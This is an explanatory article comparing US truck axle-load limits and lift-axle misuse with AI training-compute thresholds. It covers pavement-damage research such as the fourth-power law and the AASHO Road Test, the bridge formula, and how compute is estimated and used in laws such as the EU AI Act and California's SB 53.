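# Axle-load limits, lift axles and training-compute thresholds: what truck rules suggest for AI rules that count computation

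## Axle-load limits, lift axles and training-compute thresholds

An axle-load limit is the maximum weight that one truck axle, or a group of axles close together, may legally put on the road. A training-compute threshold is the amount of calculation used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model above which a law places extra duties on the model's developer. In both cases, lawmakers wanted to prevent a harm that is hard to measure, so they based the rule on something easier to measure. Axle-load limits are much older, with those on US Interstate highways dating from 1956. Truck operators have had decades to learn where the measurement doesn't match the harm. The lift axle, which a driver can raise off the road or lower to share the load, is a clear example of this mismatch.

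### One truck, two sets of axle weights

In June 2010, sensors in a state road in Howard County, Maryland, recorded the axle weights of passing trucks. Fu and Moffatt (2011), in *Examine Impact to Highways/Structures*, used the records to describe a typical loaded dump truck. They averaged the data for 1,645 four-axle trucks weighing between 65,000 and 70,000 pounds. The resulting typical truck weighed 67,669 pounds and had a lift axle just ahead of its two rear axles.

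Suppose that truck pulls into a weigh station with its lift axle down. Its total weight is under the 70,000 pounds that Maryland allows a registered dump truck of this type, and the officer waves it on. Ten miles later the driver flips a switch to raise the lift axle. The table gives the weight on each axle before and after, in pounds, assuming, as Fu and Moffatt do, that the two rear axles take up the extra load equally.

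| Axle | Lift axle down | Lift axle up |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 13,881 | 13,881 |
| Lift axle | 12,559 | 0 |
| First rear | 20,696 | 26,976 |
| Second rear | 20,533 | 26,812 |
| Whole truck | 67,669 | 67,669 |

The truck's total weight is unchanged, but its rear pair of axles now carries almost 54,000 pounds instead of about 41,000. Fu and Moffatt calculated that the truck now does about three times as much damage to the pavement, because damage rises much faster than load. As a rule of thumb, it rises with roughly the fourth power of the load.

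Some drivers lower the lift axle for the weigh station and raise it afterwards, a practice that Fu and Moffatt, drawing on an earlier national review, call "not uncommon". *Enforcement and Truck Size and Weight Regulations* (1995), a working paper for the US Federal Highway Administration, had already described it and explained that the truck costs less to run with the axle raised, although it damages the pavement more.

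### Why a legislator uses a proxy

Axle weight is a proxy for road damage. A proxy is a measurable quantity that a rule uses in place of the harm it is meant to prevent. Billing owners for the damage each truck does would be more direct, but that damage is hard to measure because pavement wears out over years, from many trucks and from the weather.

Damage from overweight axles comes to light indirectly. For the Federal Highway Administration's *Comprehensive Truck Size and Weight Limits Study*, analysts ran a pavement-design program twice on the same sections of Interstate, once with the actual traffic and once without the overweight axles. Without them, asphalt sections lasted 19 to 34 percent longer before their first rehabilitation, and concrete sections up to 10 percent longer. The cost is large, but it comes as a repair due some years early, which nobody could trace to a particular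 truck. When Fu and Moffatt surveyed the state transportation departments, 22 of the 28 that answered were unsure how much trucks contribute to pavement damage. An officer with a scale, by contrast, can measure a truck's weight while the truck and its driver are still there.

With AI, the difficulty is mostly timing. Regulators would be certain of some harms, such as a model helping an attacker break into computer systems, only after they had happened. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a report for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) note that such harms can be severe or irreversible once a model is in use, and that regulators therefore need an indicator they can check beforehand. Training compute meets that need because a developer can estimate it while planning the training, before there is a model to test.

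A proxy's weakness is that people who know how they are being assessed change their behavior to suit the assessment. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, recounts that the economist Charles Goodhart made this point in 1975. A truck driver who lowers an axle for the scale is one example.

Another difference is that axle load is a more direct proxy for harm than training compute, which gives the truck rule an advantage. An axle presses on the pavement it wears out. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes training compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves an imperfect proxy for the risk it poses.

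### What the road rules measure

An axle is the crosswise beam or shaft with wheels at each end, and an axle group is a set of consecutive axles taken together. For legal purposes, though, what counts as one axle depends on spacing. The Federal Highway Administration's *Bridge Formula Weights* (2019) gives the definitions and the limits for the Interstate highways:

- Axles whose centers are no more than 40 inches apart count as a single axle. Together they may carry 20,000 pounds.
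- Consecutive axles whose centers are more than 40 and up to 96 inches apart form a tandem, which may carry 34,000 pounds.
- Gross weight is the weight of the whole vehicle and its load. It may not exceed 80,000 pounds.

A common five-axle tractor-trailer can reach the gross weight limit exactly, with 12,000 pounds on the front axle and 34,000 on each of two tandems. It must also be long enough to satisfy the bridge formula, which sets the allowed weight on a set of axles from their number and spacing. The formula replaces the tandem limit at a spacing of 97 inches, where it allows 38,000 pounds on two axles, so one extra inch raises the limit by 4,000 pounds. The road does not get that much stronger over an inch, but a rule based on a measurement needs a cutoff.

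These federal limits apply to Interstates, though some states kept higher limits they already had. Rules for other roads vary by state. The Maryland dump truck, recorded on a state road, would exceed the Interstate tandem limit even with its lift axle down.

The Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Vehicle Code* (2004) defines a lift axle as any axle that can go up or down by mechanical means. Berg (2010), in *Lift Axle Considerations*, a guide for the trucking trade, adds that the engine does not drive these axles, that they sit ahead of or behind the driven pair, and that air bags press them onto the road. The driver controls them with a switch or an air valve, and can let some air out so that the wheels stay on the ground but carry less weight. Truckers also call them "cheater axles".

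Raising a lift axle can be legitimate, since a driver may have to do it to get around a tight corner. Michigan suspends its axle limits during such a turn, and officers who want to weigh the truck must wait until the axle is fully down again. The scale therefore measures the axle loads with the lift axle down, as it should be on the open road, though the driver may not always keep it down there.

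### What the AI rules measure

The AI models these laws cover are very large collections of numbers, called parameters, arranged to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training a model means repeatedly running data through it and adjusting the parameters. For a language model, the data is mostly text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step such as multiplying or adding two numbers. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) warn against confusing this total with a computer's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. The difference is like that between miles and miles per hour. Their example is Nvidia's A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations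 per second. At that rate, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

There are two usual ways to estimate the total for a whole model, and guidelines for developers in the European Commission's *Training compute of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either. One starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. The other starts from the model itself:

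training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token forward through the model takes about two, roughly a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. The formula suits large language models that use every parameter to process every token. Some newer designs use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, and for those Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the active ones.

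Take a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) and 15 trillion training tokens (1.5 × 10^13):

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

About 48,000 A100 chips running at top speed would take a week to do this. They would take two weeks at half speed, the rate the European Commission assumes in one of its examples.

Because the formula multiplies parameters by training tokens, a smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. In the guidelines' worked example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another model, with only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion tokens, comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

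Developers use compute at several points in a model's life. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a language model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. Post-training follows and includes reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Inference is the computation a finished model does when it answers a question or carries out a task. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, usually to get some of the stronger model's ability at lower cost.

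According to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research group Epoch AI, pretraining used to account for 90 to 99 percent of training compute, so counting only pretraining captured nearly all of it. Developers now rely much more on distillation and on post-training that teaches models to reason.

The two main legal thresholds are 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 FLOP in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, as Rijo explains in *Explaining frontier model* (2026). New York has adopted the California figure. The model in the worked example is 10% below the EU threshold, and its developer would need about eleven times as much compute to reach California's.

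A developer may legally pass a compute threshold, unlike someone who drives an overweight truck without a permit. Passing 10^25 FLOP gives the developer duties, such as testing the model and reporting to the authorities. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a compute threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, and Heim and Koessler defend thresholds on the same ground. They concede that compute is a crude guide to risk, and would use closer tests to decide which safety measures a model needs. Some errors therefore matter less than they would in road law. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork and testing. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because the closer tests may then never happen unless regulators have another way to bring the model under the rules, as they do in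 the EU.

### The question

No one appears to have published a comparison of truck rules and compute thresholds. The nearest thing is a thought experiment in Frazier and Reddie (2025), *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, about heavy Ford F-150 pickups and small Fiats. Experienced drivers take the F-150s down a narrow city street at 10 miles per hour, while inexperienced teenagers drive the Fiats at 90. The Fiats are plainly more dangerous. Frazier and Reddie conclude that AI law should be based mainly on how people use a system and what data went into it, with compute at most a trigger for a closer look.

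Their example is about crashes, which depend heavily on the driver. Road wear is different, since a careful driver's axles press on the pavement as hard as a careless one's, and this is why road law limits weight as well as speed. Still, lift axles give their argument some support, because they make road wear depend partly on how the truck is used. The same truck with the same load does three times as much damage when the driver raises the lift axle.

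The comparison could turn out to be a poor one, partly because raising a lift axle changes the measured quantity itself, so a second weighing would reveal the overload. The compute already used to train a model does not change, but the model can become more capable after the count, for instance if someone gives it more computing at inference. A developer can also distill the model into a second one with a much smaller count of its own. Whether such changes are enough like a raised axle for road authorities' remedies to be useful depends first on how closely axle load and training compute track the harms they are meant to limit.

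## How axle load predicts road damage

Most highways have an asphalt surface over a base of crushed stone and a subbase of sand and gravel, with soil below. Engineers call this a flexible pavement because the layers bend a little under each wheel and then recover. A rigid pavement has a concrete slab and bends much less. According to *Pavement*, a chapter of the US Department of Transportation's 2000 truck size and weight study, only 11 percent of the country's hard-surfaced highways have concrete slabs (some under a layer of asphalt), but about half of the Interstate mileage does.

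Each passing wheel bends the asphalt and stretches its underside. After enough repetitions the asphalt cracks, which engineers call fatigue cracking. Wheels also push material out of their path and leave ruts. Engineers at the AASHO Road Test, a large US experiment of the late 1950s, dug trenches across rutted asphalt and found that, on average, only 9 percent of the rut depth came from the soil. The rest came from the layers above, where much of the material had apparently moved sideways. Cracks, ruts and patches contribute to roughness, the unevenness that drivers feel.

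Concrete slabs crack too, and they can fault, meaning that the pavement on one side of a joint or crack sits higher than on the other. Every concrete failure at the Road Test followed pumping, in which material escapes from beneath the slab under traffic and leaves a gap.

A truck's weight reaches the pavement through its axles, so weight per axle matters more than gross weight. *Pavement* compares a three-axle truck weighing 54,000 pounds with a four-axle truck weighing 64,000. The heavier truck does 14 percent less fatigue damage to concrete and 4 percent less to asphalt, because it has one more axle to share the load. It causes 12 percent more rutting, but it also carries more freight, and for the same amount of freight it does less damage of all three kinds.

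### The AASHO Road Test

By the late 1940s, state highway officials were trying to set weight limits and design roads without knowing how much damage a heavier axle did. The American Association of State Highway Officials (AASHO) sponsored the Road Test to find out. The Highway Research Board, part of the National Academy of Sciences, ran it near Ottawa, Illinois, on the planned route of Interstate 80. The board's report, *The AASHO Road Test* (1962), summarizes the design and findings.

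Contractors built six loops of road, each with asphalt along one straight and concrete along the other. They divided the loops into 468 asphalt and 368 concrete test sections of varying thickness. One loop carried no traffic. The other five had two lanes each, and every truck in a lane had the same axle load. Across the lanes, loads ranged from 2,000 pounds on a single axle to 48,000 pounds on a tandem axle. Many pavement designs appeared in more than one loop, so engineers could compare how the same design held up under different loads.

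Army drivers drove trucks loaded with concrete blocks around the loops for nearly 19 hours a day, usually six days a week, from October 1958 to November 1960. They covered more than 17 million miles, and the pavements that survived had taken 1,114,000 axle loads. Many pavements failed because the engineers had deliberately made them too thin, since a pavement that survived would show only the minimum number of loads it could take.

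The engineers also needed a measure of pavement wear. A panel that included highway engineers and people from the trucking and car industries rated 138 sections of ordinary road in three states on a scale from 0 to 5. Field crews measured the same sections for roughness, cracking, patching and, on asphalt, rutting. The engineers then developed a formula that estimated the panel's average rating from these measurements, and they called the result the serviceability index. Roughness tracked the ratings most closely. The engineers calculated the index for each test section every two weeks. New asphalt averaged 4.2, and a section left the test when its index fell to 1.5.

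### The fourth-power law

The engineers fitted an equation to the decline of each pavement. For asphalt it is:

serviceability = 4.2 − 2.7 × (N / ρ)^β

Here N is the number of axle passes so far, ρ is the number that brings the pavement down to 1.5, and β sets the shape of the decline. Addis and Whitmarsh (1981), in *Relative Damaging Power of Wheel Loads in Mixed Traffic*, a report from a British government laboratory, give the fitted values for single axles:

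ρ = 10^5.93 × (D + 1)^9.36 / (L + 1)^4.79

β = 0.40 + 0.081 × (L + 1)^3.23 / (D + 1)^5.19

L is the axle load in thousands of pounds. D is the structural number, a weighted sum of the pavement's layer thicknesses. An inch of asphalt adds about as much to it as three inches of crushed stone or four of gravel subbase. A pavement with 5 inches of asphalt, 6 of crushed stone and 9 of gravel has a structural number of about 4.

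Suppose the highway agency resurfaces that pavement when its serviceability falls to 2.5, a common choice. The equations give it a life of about 1.1 million passes of an 18,000-pound axle, or about 750,000 passes of a 20,000-pound axle. One pass of the heavier axle therefore uses up about 1.47 times as much of the pavement's life. Engineers who made such comparisons across many loads noticed that the ratios came close to a simple rule, the fourth-power law:

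damage by axle A / damage by axle B ≈ (load A / load B)^4

For these two axles, the rule gives (20/18)^4, or 1.52. Doubling an axle's load from 10,000 to 20,000 pounds multiplies the damage by 16 under the rule and by about 14 under the full equations. The rule approximates a curve that engineers fitted to one set of data rather than derived from the physics of asphalt or soil.

The Road Test found that pavements bend roughly in proportion to the load, but the rule is steeper because a pavement's life falls much faster than its bending rises. Asphalt sections that sank about 0.035 inches under an 18,000-pound axle in spring lasted about a million passes of that axle, while those that sank 0.073 inches, about twice as far, lasted only 100,000.

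Engineers use the law to add up the damage from mixed traffic in a common unit, the equivalent single axle load (ESAL). One ESAL is the damage done by one pass of an 18,000-pound single axle, and a pass of a 20,000-pound axle counts as about 1.5. *Pavements and TS&W Regulations*, a working paper from an earlier phase of the federal truck size and weight (TS&W) study, gives the standard values for a 34,000-pound tandem axle as about 1.1 ESALs on asphalt and 2.0 on concrete. A tractor-trailer at the 80,000-pound limit has two such tandems and a front axle that adds about 0.2 ESALs, for a total of about 2.4 on asphalt and 4.2 on concrete.

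### Spreading a load over more axles

The same reasoning shows what an extra axle is worth. Suppose n axles share a load W equally, and the damage done by each axle is a constant k times its load raised to the power p. Each axle carries W/n, so:

total damage = n × k × (W/n)^p = k × W^p × n^(1−p)

If the exponent p is 4, two axles sharing a load equally do one-eighth of the damage that a single axle would, and three do one twenty-seventh. If p is 3, the fractions are a quarter and a ninth. Spreading the load reduces damage whenever p is greater than 1, and makes no difference when p is 1. Raising a lift axle so that two equally loaded axles carry what three did multiplies their damage by 3.4 if p is 4, and by 2.25 if p is 3.

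This derivation assumes that each axle damages the road independently of the others, which is reasonable when axles are far apart. When axles are only a few feet apart, their stresses on the pavement overlap. The surface sinks further, which adds to the damage, but the pull on the underside of the asphalt can be weaker than it would be under two widely spaced axles.

The Road Test showed which tandem loads did the same damage as a given single axle. The table compares them with the tandem loads that the fourth-power law would give if the two axles acted independently. All loads are in pounds.

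| Single axle | Equivalent tandem if axles were independent | Equivalent tandem on asphalt | Equivalent tandem on concrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | 30,300 | 33,000 | 29,000 |
| 22,400 | 37,700 | 41,000 | 36,000 |

On asphalt, tandem axles did less damage than the formula implies. The difference was about 9 percent in load, which under the fourth-power law means that independent axles would have done about 40 percent more damage than the tandem. On concrete, tandems did slightly more damage than the formula implies.

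The Road Test did not include tridems, which are groups of three axles, so engineers extended its results to cover them. *Effects of Truck Size and Weights on Highway Infrastructure and Operations* (Luskin and Walton, 2001), a review for the Texas highway department, cites the resulting values for a medium-strength asphalt pavement. Two 18,000-pound axles count as 1.38 ESALs in a tandem, compared with 2 if they were independent, and three count as 1.66 in a tridem, compared with 3. The tridem value deserves less trust because it is extrapolated. A later Federal Highway Administration research review describes laboratory work and computer models in which tridems cause less cracking but more rutting than single axles with the same weight per axle.

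### The dispute over the exponent

The economists Small and Winston (1986), in *Optimal Highway Durability*, reanalyzed the original data and criticized the statistical method. The AASHO researchers had fitted their curve 548 times, once for each combination of load and pavement, and then used the results as the data for a second round of fitting. Many of the curves fitted poorly and overestimated how long pavements would last. Small and Winston instead used the observed number of passes that brought each section down to 2.5, with a method that allows for sections that never fell that far.

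In Small and Winston's version, the exponent on load fell from 4.79 to 3.65 for asphalt and from 4.62 to 3.24 for concrete. The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, because AASHO's are for a decline to 1.5. Small and Winston nevertheless concluded that the data fit something closer to a third-power law, and they repeated the finding in *Road Work*, a book with Carol Evans. Their figure for concrete rests on less evidence, since 191 of the 264 concrete sections they used outlasted the test. But later experience supports their view that the original equations were too optimistic. Some of the thicker concrete sections became part of Interstate 80 and lasted only about half as long as the equations had predicted.

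The summary of a 1989 study for the Trucking Research Institute, quoted in *Pavements and TS&W Regulations*, says the study "refutes the existence of a universal fourth power law". The study found that the exponent depended on the type of pavement, its thickness and the type of damage, and was usually about two or three. Small and Winston also found an exponent below four and, unlike truckers, had no interest in a low estimate of the damage trucks do.

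Other researchers have found higher exponents. Addis and Whitmarsh pointed out that each Road Test lane carried only one axle load, whereas ordinary roads carry a random mix. They used AASHO's equations to simulate mixed traffic on a computer, calculating how much serviceability the pavement lost to each group of wheels, given its condition at the time. The exponent stayed between about 3 and 4 on strong pavements, but was about 6 on the weakest pavement under wheels at or above the British legal limit. Their method inherits any faults in AASHO's equations, which, as they noted, implausibly predict that light loads wear a new pavement faster than heavy ones do.

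The range widens further when researchers measure one kind of damage at a time. Luskin and Walton cite a French study that found an exponent of about 2 for fatigue cracking and about 8 for rutting, and an international review that put the exponent for concrete above 11. The theoretical models in *Pavement* produce very different results for rutting. The table shows the models' damage factors, where 1.0 is the damage done by an 18,000-pound single axle. The front axle has one tire at each end, and all the others have two.

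| Axle or group | Load (pounds) | Concrete fatigue | Asphalt fatigue | Asphalt rutting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front axle | 12,000 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Single | 20,000 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Tandem | 34,000 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Tridem | 51,000 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

For a 20,000-pound single axle, both fatigue factors are close to the fourth-power figure of 1.5. The rutting factors for the single axle, tandem and tridem are the load divided by 18,000 pounds, which means an exponent of 1. Researchers have not settled on an exponent for rutting. If it is 1, spreading a load over more axles does nothing to prevent ruts, and gross weight would predict them as well as axle weight does, but if the French figure is right, spreading the load helps greatly.

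The Road Test and fatigue theory also give different values for tandem axles on concrete. A 34,000-pound tandem is equivalent to 2.0 standard axles in the Road Test results, but only 1.1 in fatigue theory. This may be because the Road Test's concrete failed after pumping had removed the support under the slabs, while the theoretical factor covers only fatigue.

The exponent matters more when the loads being compared are further apart. An axle carrying 24,000 pounds, 20 percent over the Interstate limit for a single axle, does 1.7 times as much damage as one at the limit under a third-power law and 2.1 times as much under a fourth-power law. Either figure is a good reason to have a limit. But a truck's 18,000-pound axle does 729 times the damage of a car's 2,000-pound axle under a third-power law and 6,561 times under a fourth-power law. In *Highway Legend*, the American Trucking Associations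 object to the popular claim that one truck does as much damage as 9,600 cars, partly because the Road Test's engineers made some pavements too thin on purpose. The industry has an obvious interest in disputing the claim, but such ratios do depend heavily on the exponent. Axle-load limits depend on it much less, because they deal with a narrow range of heavy loads.

In 1979, after criticism from the Congressional Budget Office, the Federal Highway Administration stopped using the original equivalent single-axle load (ESAL) values in its studies of highway costs and truck weights. In a later review, the agency called ESALs "widely discredited" because they come from a short test at one site, measure only roughness, and have no sound basis for tridems (groups of three axles). But it acknowledged that they describe the average effect of single and tandem axles reasonably well under typical conditions.

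### What axle weight leaves out

The same axle does very different amounts of damage on different roads. According to federal estimates that Luskin and Walton report, an 80,000-pound tractor-trailer causes about 9 cents of pavement damage per mile on a rural Interstate and $5.90 per mile on a rural local road. Thin pavements wear out faster, and thickening a concrete slab from 9 to 10 inches roughly doubles the traffic it can carry. Axle weight can therefore show which of two trucks will damage a given road more, but the cost of the damage depends mostly on the road.

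Road damage also depends on the season. At the Road Test, 80 percent of the failures in the main asphalt sections came in spring, although only 25 percent of the traffic did. The thawing ground held more water, which weakened the pavement.

Some road wear comes from weather rather than traffic. In an FHWA analysis of long-term pavement records, environmental factors account for 36 percent of all damage to asphalt that has carried normal traffic for 15 years. Small and Winston, by contrast, assumed that weather mainly worsens traffic damage and does little by itself. The Road Test could show little about slow aging because it lasted only two years.

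Trucks with the same axle weights can also do different amounts of damage, depending on their tires. The usual ESAL sum counts a 12,000-pound front axle as about 0.2, but theoretical models put its fatigue damage to asphalt at 1.4, nearly as much as a 20,000-pound axle with double tires, because single tires concentrate the load on a smaller area. Tire pressures also rose, from 75–80 pounds per square inch at the Road Test to about 100 in the mid-1980s. *Pavements and TS&W Regulations* suggests that an increase from 75 to 100 raises wear by about 15 percent on the thick pavements of major highways.

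A moving truck also bounces, which varies the load on the road. If an axle presses down with 22,000 pounds at one moment and 18,000 at the next, the fourth-power law predicts 6 percent more damage than from two steady 20,000-pound loads. But bumps in the road cause the bouncing, so the hardest impacts tend to fall on the same spots. Some researchers estimate that damage there can be two to four times what the truck's static weight would cause.

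Despite these complications, axle load is still the main thing to measure when predicting the fatigue damage a truck will cause. In *Truck factors affecting dynamic loads and road damage*, Gillespie and Karamihas simulated a family of trucks on asphalt and concrete and found that fatigue damage depended mainly on axle load across a range of pavement designs.

### How much pavement life overweight axles cost

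The Federal Highway Administration's comparison of Interstate pavements with and without overweight axles shows which kinds of damage increase most under heavy loads. The agency counted single axles above 20,500 pounds and tandem axles above 35,000 pounds as overweight, thresholds slightly above the legal limits. Some of these axles were legal because the truck had a special permit.

The table gives the model's results for two asphalt sections in each of two locations. It shows how many years each section took to reach the limit for each kind of damage, first with all traffic and then without the overweight axles. The limit for rutting, for example, was a depth of 0.4 inches.

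| Asphalt section | Rutting | Fatigue cracking | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location 1, first section | 26.1 → 31.1 | 30.9 → 37.8 | 34.3 → 34.9 |
| Location 1, second section | 25.2 → 33.1 | over 50 in both cases | 38.3 → 39.2 |
| Location 2, first section | 4.2 → 5.2 | 7.1 → 9.2 | 15.2 → 15.3 |
| Location 2, second section | 5.1 → 6.4 | 13.5 → 18.1 | 35.9 → 36.4 |

Without the overweight axles, the asphalt took 19 to 31 percent longer to develop deep ruts and 23 to 33 percent longer to crack. (The study's text gives 34 percent as the largest gain, slightly above the figures in its appendix.) Rutting reached its limit first in every section, so it determined when the road needed work. Roughness took only 1 to 2 percent longer to develop. This fits poorly with the fourth-power law, because the Road Test's measure of wear depended mainly on roughness.

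Removing the overweight axles helped concrete less. In three of the four concrete sections, faulting took 10 to 13 percent longer to reach its limit, and roughness took 6 to 11 percent longer. The fourth section did not reach any limit within 50 years, with or without the overweight axles. None of these sections failed by cracking, which may explain why the gains were smaller than an exponent above 11 would suggest. The Federal Highway Administration notes that damage rises much less steeply with axle weight when concrete fails by faulting than when it cracks.

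These figures probably overstate what perfect enforcement would achieve. The analysts removed the overweight axles without moving their freight to legal ones, so part of the gain comes from less traffic. This matters most for rutting. If ruts depend on total weight, as the theoretical models suggest, spreading the same freight over more axles would prevent few ruts.

Axle load is therefore a good proxy for fatigue cracking in asphalt, at least for comparing trucks on the same road. It is less reliable for rutting and for concrete, where results vary with the study and with how the pavement fails, and it is a poor guide to how soon an Interstate will become rough. The case for an axle-load limit requires only that damage rise faster than load, not that the exponent be known exactly. For fatigue cracking, every estimate here meets that condition.

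## How lift axles are used and misused

A fixed axle always carries part of the load, but a lift axle reduces pavement wear only when it is down and pressing on the road hard enough. On many trucks, whether it is depends on the driver and on whoever set the air pressure.

### How air pressure sets the load

Lift axles have different names depending on where they sit. A pusher is ahead of the drive axles, which are the ones the engine turns, and a tag is behind them. Concrete mixers often have a booster, or stinger, which is an axle on long arms that swing down well behind the truck's body.

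In the suspensions Berg describes, the driver raises the axle by letting air out of the bags that press it down, and a second set of bags or a set of steel springs pulls it up.

The force from an air bag is its pressure multiplied by the area it pushes on. Suppose a lift axle has two bags, each pushing on 100 square inches, with air at 60 pounds per square inch. Together they press down with 12,000 pounds of force. Halving the pressure reduces that to 6,000 pounds, and the other axles carry the difference. If nobody changes the pressure, the lift axle carries roughly the same load whether the truck is full or empty.

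For *The Impact of Specialized Hauling Vehicles on Pavement and Bridge Deterioration*, Walton, Murphy and colleagues (2017) weighed a concrete mixer in Texas that had a front axle, two drive axles, a pusher and a booster. They tried six combinations of raised and lowered axles, some with the drum empty and some with about 30,000 pounds of stone, sand and water in it. With the booster up, the pusher carried 4,800 pounds when the drum was empty and 4,200 when it was full. Nearly all the added weight went onto the drive axles.

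The table gives the weights in pounds for the full drum. The last column shows the total damage, calculated by applying the fourth-power law to each axle, relative to the damage with both lift axles down.

| Lift axles | Front | Pusher | Two drive axles | Booster | Relative damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both up | 10,600 | 0 | 51,700 | 0 | 4.4 |
| Pusher down | 8,800 | 4,200 | 49,800 | 0 | 3.7 |
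| Booster down | 20,400 | 0 | 28,400 | 14,700 | 1.5 |
| Both down | 18,600 | 6,000 | 23,650 | 14,650 | 1.0 |

Lowering only the pusher took just 1,900 pounds off the drive axles, leaving them above the 46,000 pounds that Texas allows on a mixer's drive axles, even on state highways. The booster made a much bigger difference because it sits far back and pushes up on the rear of the frame, which shifts weight forward onto the front axle. The damage figures somewhat overstate the booster's benefit, since they are calculated as if all tires were alike and the front axle has only one tire at each end.

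On the Texas trucks that Walton and colleagues examined, a switch in the cab raised and lowered the axle, and a separate regulator, typically outside the cab, set the pressure. Workshop staff calibrated the regulator, so the driver could lift the axle from the seat but couldn't adjust its load. Some other trucks give the driver more control, and some give less. *What to Consider When Choosing Lift Axles* (Park, 2019) describes systems that lower the axle automatically when the pressure in the truck's air suspension shows that the load is heavy.

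### Why operators fit lift axles and why they raise them

Operators mainly fit lift axles to carry more freight legally. The federal bridge formula is:

W = 500 × [L × N / (N − 1) + 12N + 36]

W is the allowed weight in pounds on a set of axles, rounded to the nearest 500. L is the distance in feet between the first and last axles, and N is the number of axles. For a truck with 20 feet between its first and last axles, the formula allows 51,000 pounds on three axles, 55,500 on four, 60,500 on five and 66,000 on six. A booster raises the limit further because it also increases L. If it adds 15 feet, the three-axle truck becomes a four-axle truck with a limit of 65,500 pounds.

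Maryland allows dump trucks even more extra weight for adding an axle. According to Fu and Moffatt, a three-axle dump truck registered after June 1994 may weigh 55,000 pounds, while one with four axles may weigh 70,000. In Canada, Ontario has allowed up to 140,000 pounds on an eight-axle combination since 1971, according to Agarwal and Billing's *The Effect of Ontario's Weight Regulations on Commercial Vehicle Design*. Truck builders responded with a wide variety of designs, and Agarwal and Billing suggest that some were not entirely desirable.

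The extra payload can justify a high price. Walton and colleagues put the cost of a truck with lift axles at $150,000 to $240,000. Yet staff at a large quarry in central Texas, which was handling around 1,300 trucks a day, told them that such trucks had gone from fewer than ten a day to about half of all traffic within a decade.

Operators have good reason to raise a lift axle when the truck is empty, since the truck doesn't need it and keeping it up saves tire wear and some fuel. Raising it then also does little harm to the road. By the fourth-power law, the Texas mixer with an empty drum and both lift axles up did about 4 percent of the damage it did with a full drum and both axles up. Saskatchewan bans lift axles without a permit but exempts automatic ones that come up only when the truck is empty.

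Drivers also raise lift axles to turn. The wheels on many lift axles can't steer, so in a tight corner they scrape sideways across the pavement, which wears the tires and strains the axle. According to a national review that Fu and Moffatt cite, a lowered lift axle makes the truck harder to turn and may cause it to jackknife on a slippery road. But raising the axle during the turn makes the truck less stable and more likely to roll over. Some newer lift axles steer themselves, like the wheels on a shopping cart, and can stay down in a corner, although the driver must lift or lock them to reverse.

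Drivers also raise lift axles on soft or uneven ground, which puts more weight on the wheels that drive the truck. At a paving project in Austin, drivers normally raised their lift axles before entering the site to make their trucks easier to maneuver. Manufacturers expect this, and Park reports that a pair of drive axles rated for 40,000 pounds on the road may have a "jobsite rating" of 55,000, under conditions such as a top speed of 5 miles per hour. A driver who leaves the site with the axle still up may therefore be putting too much weight on the road, even though the truck is strong enough for the load.

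### Four ways to use a lift axle

Suppose a lift axle and two drive axles share 48,000 pounds equally, so each carries 16,000. With the lift axle up, each drive axle carries 24,000, and the damage rises by a factor of (3/2)^3 under a fourth-power law or (3/2)^2 under a third-power law, as calculated in the previous section.

The table adds two cases in which the lift axle is down but carries too little weight. Loads are in pounds, and damage is relative to equal sharing of the load.

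| Position of lift axle | Load on lift axle | Load on each drive axle | Damage, fourth power | Damage, third power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down, equal share | 16,000 | 16,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Down, half its share | 8,000 | 20,000 | 1.65 | 1.34 |
| Down, a quarter of its share | 4,000 | 22,000 | 2.38 | 1.74 |
| Up | 0 | 24,000 | 3.38 | 2.25 |

These figures treat the axles as independent. Fu and Moffatt calculated their threefold increase for the Maryland dump truck, from 2.0 to 6.5 ESALs on asphalt and from 4.3 to 12.5 on concrete, with the full Road Test equations, which allow for closely spaced axles. They also found that raising the axle nearly doubled the bending force on a bridge's deck, the slab that the wheels run on, but made almost no difference to the main beams of bridges 30 feet long or more. Beams that long respond mostly to the weight of the whole truck.

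People who write about lift axles often run together four ways of using them, which have very different effects on the road.

**Lowering the axle and keeping it down.** If the pressure is right, this gives the road the protection that the higher weight limit assumes.

If a driver lowers the lift axle only for the weigh station, the station records the truck as legal, but the road gets almost no benefit. On a 20-mile trip with the axle down for only the mile around the station, the truck does about 3.3 times as much road damage as it would with the axle down throughout.

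**Some drivers leave the lift axle up when loaded, either to turn or through carelessness.** Raising the axle for a turn does little harm if the driver soon lowers it again. Maryland lets drivers keep it up for a quarter of a mile before and after a permitted raise. Two such turns in 20 miles would put the axle up for about one mile and add 12 percent to the damage. A driver who forgets to lower it after the first turn can do as much damage as one who is cheating.

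A driver can lower the lift axle with too little pressure, which leaves too much weight on the drive axles. The lift axle's wheels are on the ground and may be turning, so the truck looks legal from the roadside. Only a scale or a pressure gauge will show the overload. With too much pressure, the lift axle itself carries more than it should.

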